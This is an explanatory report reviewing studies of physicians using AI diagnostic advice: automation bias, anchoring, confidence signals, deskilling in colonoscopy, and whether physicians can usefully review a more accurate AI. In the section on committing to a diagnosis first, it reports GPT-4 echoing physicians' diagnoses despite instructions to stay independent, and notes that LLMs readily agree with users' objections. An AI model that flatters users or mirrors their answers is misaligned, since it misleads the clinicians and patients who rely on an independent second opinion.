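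The trial does not measure how much accuracy physicians lose in ordinary use, because its advice was wrong half the time, more often than in ordinary use. If advice were wrong in one case in 20, the same loss per wrong answer would lower the average score by little more than one point.

Even that calculation assumes physicians respond to rare errors as they do to common ones. A participant who spotted one planted error might have become suspicious of the other answers, whereas a GP who has seen 50 good answers in a row may hardly read the next one. In that respect, the trial may understate the loss per error.

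The trial may also overstate the effect of wrong advice. An LLM's natural errors tend to occur in cases that also mislead physicians, as in the Spanish simulation. A planted error can fall on a case the physician would have solved alone, so she has more to lose by following it. And because everyone in the trial had access to GPT-4o, it cannot show whether physicians whose advice was wrong half the time did worse than they would have with no advice.

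### Wrong advice in imaging

Two radiology experiments compared readers by experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

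In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested how radiologists responded to mistakes made by real software. Nine radiologists, three at each level of experience, read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software and once without. In half of the scans, the software had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there.

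| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Falsely marked arteries rated certainly clear, without AI | The same arteries, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but even the most experienced mammogram readers were wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong. The mammography figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so each drop includes both the harm from wrong advice and the lost benefit of right advice. The aneurysm study compares wrong advice with no advice, which is closer to what a clinic needs to know. But each of its percentages comes from 30 ratings by three people, and only the change among inexperienced readers was clearly larger than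 chance would produce.

Physicians may be deferring to advice in general rather than to machines. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with advice from human experts. The researchers told some physicians that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The advice was wrong in two of the eight cases. Among internal and emergency physicians, 42% got both cases wrong and 17% got both right. Among radiologists, 28% got both wrong and 28% got both right. The stated source of the advice made no clear difference to accuracy.

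### What the percentages count

A hypothetical example shows why the reported rates vary so much. A physician makes a first diagnosis in each of 100 cases before reading the software's answer.

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Her first diagnosis is right | 66 | 4 |
| Her first diagnosis is wrong | 24 | 6 |

Suppose she gives up her right answer in two of the four cases at the top right. The software has then misled her in 2% of all cases, 20% of the cases where it was wrong, and 50% of the cases where it was wrong and she was initially right. If she had also reached the software's wrong answer on her own in four of the other six cases where it was wrong, her final diagnosis matches its error in six of the ten, or 60%.

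Rosbach and colleagues used the first kind of count. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. In about 7% of all the AI-assisted estimates, an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side of a clinical threshold switched to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also fell. Some of these experts might have changed their estimates after two weeks anyway, but the study had no second round without AI to measure how many. An earlier review found rates of 6% to 11% in other specialties.

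*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with residents, instead counted every answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, including errors the residents would have made without the AI.

There is less evidence from real care. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of automated ECG readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm or anti-clotting drugs. In the safety study in Kenyan clinics, clinicians fully or partly adopted harmful LLM advice more than half the time.

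*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial of a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. A classifier did barely better than guessing at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. This is good evidence that physicians did not routinely copy from the chatbot, but they could have accepted a few wrong suggestions without changing the general character of their notes.

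### Anchoring and fluent explanations

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first answer one sees. In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, clinicians made estimates on their own and then made them again two weeks later, when the first figure they saw was the AI's. That figure influenced their final estimates almost as much as their own earlier estimates did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a physician who reads advice first may look mainly for findings that confirm it. The AI interview before a visit creates the same risk.

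LLMs also present their explanations in confident prose, which may make a wrong answer more persuasive. The studies reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* had not tested this directly. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) came close to a direct test in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, which gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

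When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer 25% to 31% of the time with the single diagnosis and 30% with the step-by-step reasoning, so adding the reasoning did not make them more likely to follow a wrong answer. With the list of five diagnoses, they gave its wrong first entry 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth possibility. This is worrying for general practice, where many tools offer a list. But GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and not always in the same ones, so the wrong answers on the list may have been more plausible.

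Spitzer and colleagues also argue that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians catch errors. Radiologists shown this reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points above the group without AI. But they followed wrong answers about as often as radiologists shown a single diagnosis, so better error-catching can't explain why they were more accurate than that group.

Explanations can also fail to protect physicians from wrong AI advice. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians diagnosing patients with acute respiratory failure were right 73% of the time without AI, according to The Hospitalist. Accuracy rose by 4.4 points with a standard model and its explanations and fell by 11.3 points with a deliberately biased one. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that explanations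 did not undo this drop, even when they showed that the model was relying on something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

### Time pressure, fatigue and past success

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. The pathologists in Rosbach's study did not switch from right to wrong more often when hurried, but their errors were larger when they switched under time pressure. In the prescribing experiment, neither interruptions nor longer drug lists changed how often students relied on the software.

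Effort may matter more than time pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI help and corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. The participants were not clinicians, but a GP faces the same choice when checking means reopening old records. Checking doesn't always help, either. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments outside medicine in which people looked at all the necessary information and still followed the wrong advice.

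Fatigue is a common explanation, and *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists the end of a shift among the conditions in which people catch the fewest errors. None of the experiments above compared tired physicians with rested ones.

A tool that has been right many times may also make people less watchful. Research on automation outside medicine supports this, and both radiology teams relied on that research. Dratsch's readers began with ten correct suggestions, and Kim's saw five correct examples before they started. But neither study had a group without this introduction, so they can't show how much it contributed. Radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reported that they sometimes changed a rating because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. At other times, they changed it because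 the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked.

### Shared responsibility and the cost of disagreeing

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when each party relies on another to catch mistakes. The physician assumes that the maker tested the software, and the maker assumes that the physician will check its output. Qazi's team named this as a possible cause of automation bias when it registered its trial, but the trial did not test it. An experiment could test it by telling only some physicians that they alone would be responsible for the result.

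Physicians may also follow advice they doubt because disagreeing could have legal or professional consequences. The evidence for this is physicians' own accounts, not a controlled comparison. Two of the nine radiologists in Kim's study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Another said that referring physicians become uneasy when they hear of such a finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing.

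A radiologist who orders a scan for this reason has examined the image, reached her own view, and then acted against it to protect herself. Strictly speaking, this isn't automation bias. Teaching her to scrutinise the software more closely would not change her decision, because she already disagrees with the software.

### When physicians reject correct advice

In the invented example, the software was right in 24 of the 30 cases that the physician first got wrong. If she accepts half of those corrections, 12 patients keep a wrong diagnosis that the software could have corrected, while over-reliance harms two. With a tool this accurate, under-reliance does more harm than over-reliance unless the errors it leaves uncorrected are much less serious.

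Real physicians reject many such corrections, including more than half of those that GPT-5 offered in the French kidney trial. When GPT-4 was right, the share of Spitzer's radiologists who gave a different answer ranged from 6% with step-by-step reasoning to 25% with the list. Radiologists shown the list thus followed more of GPT-4's errors and used less of its correct advice. Students who received correct alerts still overrode them and prescribed the unsafe drug in 8.3% of scenarios.

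One explanation is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust advice because it comes from a machine. Medical Economics, summarising an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, reports that about 75% of studies on the topic find it and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. Some research suggests that people penalise a machine more heavily than a human expert for the same error rate. In *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, expert radiographers said they would change their mind after AI feedback in only 1.1% of instances. These were stated intentions, and some of the radiographers will have been right not to change their mind.

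Experts' stated opinions of AI can differ from how they use it. In Gaube's study, radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but their diagnoses were about as accurate under either label. A hospital should therefore not assume that physicians who express scepticism in a survey will catch the software's errors.

A physician may also have good reasons to reject advice that later proves correct. A GP who knows that her patient has just lost his wife may attribute his weight loss to grief and dismiss a chatbot's suggestion of bowel cancer. The chatbot lacks this information, so she has grounds to trust her own view. But a blood count is cheap and would reveal his anaemia, and she can order one without believing that the chatbot is right.

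The two kinds of error are hard to separate in practice. In Kim's study, inexperienced radiologists recommended 21 follow-up scans for false findings with the software, compared with nine without it. They also found every real aneurysm with the software, compared with 69% without it. Telling them to trust it less would probably have led to fewer needless scans but more missed aneurysms.

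## What helps physicians keep their own judgement when they use AI?

In a 2026 trial, physicians reasoned better when a coloured signal beside the AI's advice indicated how far to trust it. Other common remedies have weaker support. Physicians who made their own diagnosis first scored no higher than those who read the AI's first. Neither explanations nor training reliably stops physicians from following wrong advice. Whether long use of AI weakens a physician's own skill is disputed, and most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy.

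### A traffic light beside the advice

The LUMS team that planted errors in GPT-4o's advice in 2025 later tested a way to reduce the harm from such errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. The physicians could consult or ignore the recommendations. One group saw the recommendations alone, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light.

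To produce the rating, the software averaged the confidence scores that three LLMs from different companies gave the recommendation. According to the plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher, and green only if all three scores were 100%.

Physicians who saw the signals scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher across all six cases (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the effect may have differed between correct and wrong advice. If the signals made no difference when the advice was correct, they raised scores by about 15 points when it was wrong. But a warning could also make physicians doubt good advice. If the signals lowered scores by three points when the advice was correct, they must have raised them by about 18 points when it was wrong.

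A clinic would need to know which of these two assumptions is right, because real advice is wrong much less than half the time. If it were wrong in one case in 20, the signals would raise the average score by nearly one point on the first assumption, but lower it by about two points on the second.

The signal can also be wrong. The registered design included no deliberately false signals, so evidence of their likely effect has to come from elsewhere. A green light on a wrong diagnosis would give the physician a reason not to check it. In the Australian prescribing experiment, students missed more unsafe drugs when the software flagged a safe drug instead of the unsafe one than when they had no alerts. A red light on a correct diagnosis might lead the physician to reject it, and the colour rule makes such red lights fairly likely. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90% and the three models gave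 ratings of 90%, 85% and 80%, the light would be red, although the advice would probably still be right.

The trial may also have made the signal look more reliable than it would be in practice. The researchers inserted the errors, so the three models only had to spot mistakes they might never have made themselves. In ordinary use, an LLM makes the error, and other LLMs may make it too. All five AI systems in Warsaw gave a wrong first diagnosis in the same eight cases. If three models share an error, they may all express confidence in it.

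### Making a diagnosis before reading the AI's

It also helps if the physician commits to a diagnosis before she sees the AI's answer. Suppose a GP sees a 58-year-old man who is losing weight, and she ranks bowel cancer first, then an overactive thyroid, then depression. If the software then puts depression first, she can see the disagreement and needs a reason to change her order. If she had read the software's list first, she might have asked mainly about his mood and never considered bowel cancer.

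In the winter of 2024–25, Everett and colleagues tested whether it matters if physicians see GPT-4's answers before or after giving their own. The 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked on the six vignettes from Goh's 2024 trial. They used a version of GPT-4 with a long prompt that made it compare its reasoning with the physician's. One group of 27 entered the case and read GPT-4's diagnoses and next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using their usual references, and then pasted in the case and their answers. GPT-4 gave them its own analysis, a summary of where the two agreed and differed, and a criticism of each diagnosis. They then kept or revised their answers.

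Physicians who read GPT-4's answer first scored 85%, and those who committed to their own answer first scored 82%. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points or more. On just the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who read GPT-4's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The trial therefore gives no sign that committing first improves overall performance, and some sign that it makes performance worse.

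This result does not rule out a protective effect from committing to an answer first. GPT-4 alone scored about 90% on these cases, so physicians gained by moving towards its answers. Committing first is meant to help when the advice is wrong, and this trial had no planted errors. In the French kidney trial, where every physician in the AI group answered first, they gave up only one correct answer but kept more than half of the wrong answers that GPT-5 could have corrected. Perhaps committing first makes physicians less likely to change their answers, whether right or wrong. If so, it would help most with a tool that is often wrong and could do harm with a very accurate one.

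The group that answered before seeing GPT-4's comments improved after reading them. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case a second time.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may also take more time. Physicians spent an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 seconds when GPT-4 did, but this 57-second difference could be due to chance. Six physicians in the group told to answer first did not always do so. Without them, the difference was 92 seconds and unlikely to be due to chance. A GP who answered first at all 20 of her daily visits would spend an extra 19 to 31 minutes a day. The added time might be less in practice, because she has to form a view of the patient anyway and could record it in a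 few words.

GPT-4 also had an unexpected problem, because the physician's answers evidently influenced it even though the prompt told it to ignore them. Everett and colleagues compared the two lists of diagnoses in a random sample of 58 cases. GPT-4's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, but in only 3% when GPT-4 had answered first.

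A physician who reads such a list may think a second opinion has confirmed her diagnosis, when the software has partly repeated what she told it. Nearly all participants said seeing GPT-4's recommendations made them more confident in their own list. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, when radiology residents changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

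Software could avoid the problem by sending the model only the case, then comparing the model's answer with the physician's in a separate step. A similar change might help when an AI interviews the patient before the visit. The physician could read the patient's history but see the AI's differential only after entering her own.

### Explanations and training

Explanations often don't help physicians see why an AI's answer is wrong. In the hospital study of a deliberately biased model, explanations did not undo the harm, and Spitzer's radiologists followed wrong answers about as often when the AI gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave a single diagnosis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reaches a similar conclusion and adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer to software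 more when its answers are harder to check.

An explanation may be most useful when it refers to something the physician can check quickly. In Everett's trial, one participant noticed that GPT-4 had described a patient as having a fever, although the vignette gave a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C), which is below the usual threshold. The participant could catch this error because the temperature was in the vignette, but a false claim about how often a rare disease causes tiredness would have been harder to catch.

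When the participant objected, GPT-4 agreed immediately. But LLMs tend to agree with their users, as Everett and colleagues point out, so it might have accepted a mistaken objection too. This makes arguing with a chatbot a poor way to check whether it is right.

Training may also have prevented some errors in two trials, but not enough of them. In the first, physicians with 20 hours of AI training still scored 14 points lower when half of the advice contained planted errors. The later LUMS trial required physicians to have at least 10 hours of training, including practice in evaluating an LLM's output, and the coloured signals still improved their scores.

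General training may fall short partly because it teaches physicians that the software can be wrong but not when. Everett's team reminded participants that GPT-4 could make mistakes and encouraged them to challenge it, yet scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of the cases where physicians had answered first. More specific teaching might work better. In Medical Economics' *Saving time, improving training* (2026), Gleb Tsipursky, a behavioural scientist who runs an AI consultancy, proposes that supervisors sample AI-assisted cases, record recurring mistakes and teach from them. He gives no evidence that this reduces errors, but a clinic could test it by planting errors in practice cases before and after the teaching.

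### Fewer alerts

Clinicians who see too many alerts may stop reading them, so makers of AI systems try to show only the important ones. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* that some endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera, found their AI system's alert sounds disturbing and its false alarms potentially exhausting.

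But showing fewer alerts can mean losing useful ones. When Penda relaxed its rule on gaps in the patient's history, it removed prompts that might have led a clinician to ask a tired man about his weight.

Clinicians did not always act on alerts, even when the number was tolerable. Penda's clinicians began to resolve more of them only after a software repair, coaching and comparison with their peers, none of which changed the alert threshold.

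### The Polish colonoscopy study

The remedies so far apply to individual decisions. Over months or years, physicians who rely on AI may also become worse at working without it, which researchers call deskilling. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about this.

The most cited evidence comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. As part of a randomised trial, the software was on some days and off others. The researchers looked back at colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the software arrived and the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies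 after the software arrived, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it.

The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). Afterwards, the rate on days without AI was 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

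The drop in detection is unlikely to be due to chance, but other things changed when the software arrived. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Science Media Centre UK that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and that the extra workload could have lowered detection. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and the researchers could not fully adjust for this because the reason for the colonoscopy was missing from 37% of patients' records. They also had no data on how long the endoscopists spent looking, which would have shown whether the endoscopists were rushing.

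The results with AI strengthen these objections. After the software arrived, endoscopists using it found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, which was also below the earlier 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. Across all colonoscopies in the second period, with or without AI, the rate was about 24%. A loss of unaided skill would not readily explain a lower rate with AI, but a busier schedule or a different mix of patients could affect the rate both with and without it.

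Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently. They suggest that using AI had made endoscopists perform worse when they worked without it, and that earlier trials may therefore have exaggerated AI's benefit by comparing it with unaided performance that had already declined.

Detection also fell unevenly, from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, whose change could be due to chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. An unusually high rate tends to come down on the next measurement even if nothing has changed, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the result. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change, although the study was too small to measure this precisely.

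Budzyń and colleagues think the endoscopists may have become less motivated and less focused when the software was off. If the effect is real, the endoscopists probably hadn't forgotten what a polyp looks like, because they had an average of almost 28 years' experience and the study covered only about three months of AI use. In a later reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, and they call for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

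### After the software is gone

A study by Pedersen and colleagues had a clearer before-and-after design. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres. The table shows these results beside the Polish ones. Because the two studies counted different things, figures are comparable only within a row.

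| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps while they had the software. After it was gone, their detection rate was close to its starting level (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). This comparison adjusted for which endoscopist did each colonoscopy but not for differences between patients. The experienced endoscopists' rate did not clearly change at any stage. For both groups, the confidence interval excludes a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate (odds ratio 0.69), but not a smaller one.

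Both studies could be right, because the Polish endoscopists were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once physicians stop using the software. If so, the cause is more likely to be a lapse of attention than a loss of knowledge, and a clinic would be most vulnerable when its usual AI is briefly unavailable.

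The Norwegian result is weaker evidence about beginners. Their last phase came an average of about 17 months after their first, and they would probably have improved over that time anyway. A similar rate before and after could therefore hide a small loss, or mean that they learned less than they otherwise would have. Three of the seven beginners also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

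Other colonoscopy studies are more encouraging. In a study by Okumura and colleagues, discussed in the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, detection without AI did not decline over three years. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures when working independently. But Orzeszko's study covered only six endoscopists, and Okumura's has the same problem as the Norwegian study, since people improve with practice over three years.

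### Can AI teach the clinician?

At Penda, clinicians seemed to learn from AI Consult. By the end of the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the first check of their entries gave a red alert had fallen from 45% to about 35%, while colleagues who could not see the alerts had not improved. The first check is a useful measure because it comes before the software has commented on that visit.

Some of this improvement may be better note-taking, because a missing vital sign triggers a red alert even if the clinician measured it and didn't write it down. Penda also never took the tool away from these clinicians to see whether the improvement lasted. The rate of first alerts is weak evidence about harder skills, such as recognising an unusual disease.

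The results at Penda and in Poland may differ partly because the AI helps at different points in the clinician's work. AI Consult comments on what the clinician has already written, so she can see what she missed. The polyp software marks the screen while the endoscopist is still looking, so he can wait for the mark instead of searching. This is only a hypothesis, since the two settings differ in many other ways.

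A trial outside medicine shows that people can finish a task with AI help but learn less from it. Researchers at Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task, and half of them had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without it, Lenharo reports. The gap was especially large on questions about finding errors in code. The trial covered one short task, so it cannot show what happens over a medical career.

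### Trainees who never practise unaided

An experienced physician who stops diagnosing unaided could lose the skill, and a trainee who always has AI may never acquire it. The physician Rachael Bedard describes both situations in an essay that appeared in The Straits Times as *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026). She uses AI in her practice all the time and thinks it has improved her work, but she worries about her students and residents.

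*专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises a *Guardian* article by Simar Bajaj, a medical student and journalist at Stanford, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon at Johns Hopkins. They write that when a supervisor asked for possible diagnoses, a trainee used to struggle, produce an incomplete list and learn from what was missing, sometimes with embarrassment, but can now ask OpenEvidence and get a nearly perfect list at once. Bajaj and Sakran think a doctor who has forgotten how to reason might relearn it, but one who never learned may not be able to.

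None of the studies cited here followed trainees who learned diagnosis with an LLM and compared them with trainees who learned without one. The coding trial supports the concern, but the colonoscopy studies of beginners mostly do not. Colonoscopy is an imperfect comparison because an endoscopist using polyp software still has to guide the camera and inspect the bowel, while a chatbot can produce the entire differential diagnosis.

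Bajaj and Sakran propose that trainees regularly work through cases without AI, much as US aviation authorities advise pilots to switch off the autopilot and fly by hand. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled practice without AI for qualified clinicians too, either in routine work or in simulation. They would also measure performance with and without AI separately. They argue that shifting attention from a task AI does well to other parts of the work is not harmful in itself, as long as hospitals preserve the skills people need when the software fails or misleads them.

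Simulation with old cases lets clinicians practise without AI and without affecting patient care. If AI improves detection, switching it off during routine work means that some patients receive worse care. Because the diagnoses in old cases are known, the supervisor can also tell the trainee what each patient turned out to have.

Tsipursky would instead keep the AI and have residents explain what evidence would make each condition in the software's differential more or less likely, and what nobody could safely conclude from the record. This takes less time than a separate session without AI, but the trainee still starts from the software's list and gets no practice in thinking of conditions that aren't on it. A supervisor could cover both skills by asking for the trainee's own list first. That took about a minute longer in Everett's trial, which would be worthwhile in training even if it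 didn't improve the score on that case.

Some physicians think the loss of older skills may matter less than it seems. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery did not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to, because the technology can handle many of those complications. Physicians could also stop needing some diagnostic skills if AI becomes reliable enough. Until then, a GP who never learned to build a differential diagnosis will find it hard to notice that bowel cancer is missing from the software's list.

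## Can a physician be an effective check on an AI that is more accurate?

A physician can improve on the answers of a more accurate AI, but only if the share of its wrong answers she corrects is much larger than the share of its right answers she changes to wrong ones. The closest evidence from medicine suggests that physicians often don't achieve this.

The question became a public dispute in August 2026. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argued that AI alone is likely to do better than physicians, whether or not they use AI, at tasks such as taking a history, listing possible diagnoses and choosing tests. They expect physicians who try to correct such an AI to make its results worse. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, disagreed, saying in Axios' *Doctors argue their role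 in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop." Two of the essay's four authors have a commercial interest in the answer, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). One runs an AI clinic company, and the other has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

The case for human review depends on the physician knowing things the AI does not, making different errors, noticing when an error matters, and having time to review the AI's work. If all four conditions hold, she can be a useful check without being the better diagnostician, much as an editor can improve the work of a better writer.

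### Knowing the patient

A physician who has met the patient nearly always knows something the software doesn't, such as that his wife has just died or that he is pale. AI-drafted replies to patients' messages often missed clinical context, according to Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested physicians without this advantage. It is the version published in *Science* of the Boston study that compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced physicians reading the same emergency records, at triage and at two later points in the patients' care. Two other physicians graded the answers and could rarely tell which came from a model. The table shows how often o1 and each physician found the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

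| Point in the patient's care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Given the same information, both physicians were less accurate than the model, although one was nearly as accurate by the time of admission. A physician who signs off an AI's write-up without seeing the patient is in a similar position. A physician who has examined the patient is better placed to catch errors, but we can't tell from the study how much she would add. Brodeur and colleagues point out that clinicians also use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient sounds.

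The other experiments in the *Science* paper used written cases, and some of the gaps were larger. On the five management cases, o1-preview's median score was 89% in this version, compared with 34% for physicians with conventional resources.

### Making different errors

Physicians and older models made different errors. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians' answers to 2,133 vignettes with those of five LLMs, including GPT-4. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list of five, a physician working independently had named it 30% to 38% of the time. Adding even one physician's list to a model's list made the result more accurate.

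But in that study, a program merged the lists, giving more weight to sources that had been accurate on other cases. Each physician contributed a vote but did not review anything and could not overrule the model, so the result supports asking for a physician's independent opinion more than giving her the final decision.

Physicians may have fewer errors to catch with newer models. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with intermediate and senior physicians on 40 cases. The model missed no case that most physicians in either group diagnosed correctly before seeing its advice. The diseases were rare, which favours a model trained on text about all of them. The Warsaw results were similar on a more ordinary mix of diseases, with physicians missing seven of the eight cases that all five AI systems missed.

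### Noticing an error that matters

A physician may not notice an error even when she has the knowledge to spot it. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary-care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. For each error, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with it adequately. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, epocrates reports, yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Physicians might read more carefully when a real patient will receive the reply.

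Omissions are probably harder to notice, because every sentence on the screen can be correct and the physician has to think of what is missing herself. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) tested AI systems on 100 cases based on real questions from primary-care physicians to specialists. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions that the systems could recommend or avoid. Depending on the system, following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to mention a vital test.

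Physicians may compare better with AI on dangerous diagnoses than on diagnoses in general. In 20 teaching cases, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a physician must not miss. Brodeur and colleagues found no clear difference between the model and either trainees or fully trained physicians, but each group supplied only 16 to 18 responses, so the comparison could have missed a real difference in either direction.

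### When overriding the AI helps

A short formula shows how good a reviewer has to be. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the physician corrects, and *r* the share of its right answers that she replaces with wrong ones. Then:

**Final accuracy = p + c(1 − p) − rp**

The term c(1 − p) is her gain from correcting errors, and rp is her loss from changing right answers to wrong ones. Review helps only if the gain exceeds the loss, so c/r must exceed p/(1 − p). Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't count towards c, because the patient still has a wrong diagnosis.

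Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. The physician corrects four of its ten errors but changes five of its 90 right answers to wrong ones, leaving 89 correct. She is about seven times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a right answer, but the result is slightly worse than the AI's alone. To improve on it, she would have to be more than nine times as likely, because the AI's right answers outnumber its errors nine to one.

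The next table applies the same physician's rates (c = 40%, r = 5.6%) to AI systems of different accuracy.

| AI's accuracy | c/r must exceed | Accuracy after her review |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 83.6% |
| 90% | 9 | 89.0% |
| 95% | 19 | 91.7% |
| 98% | 49 | 93.4% |

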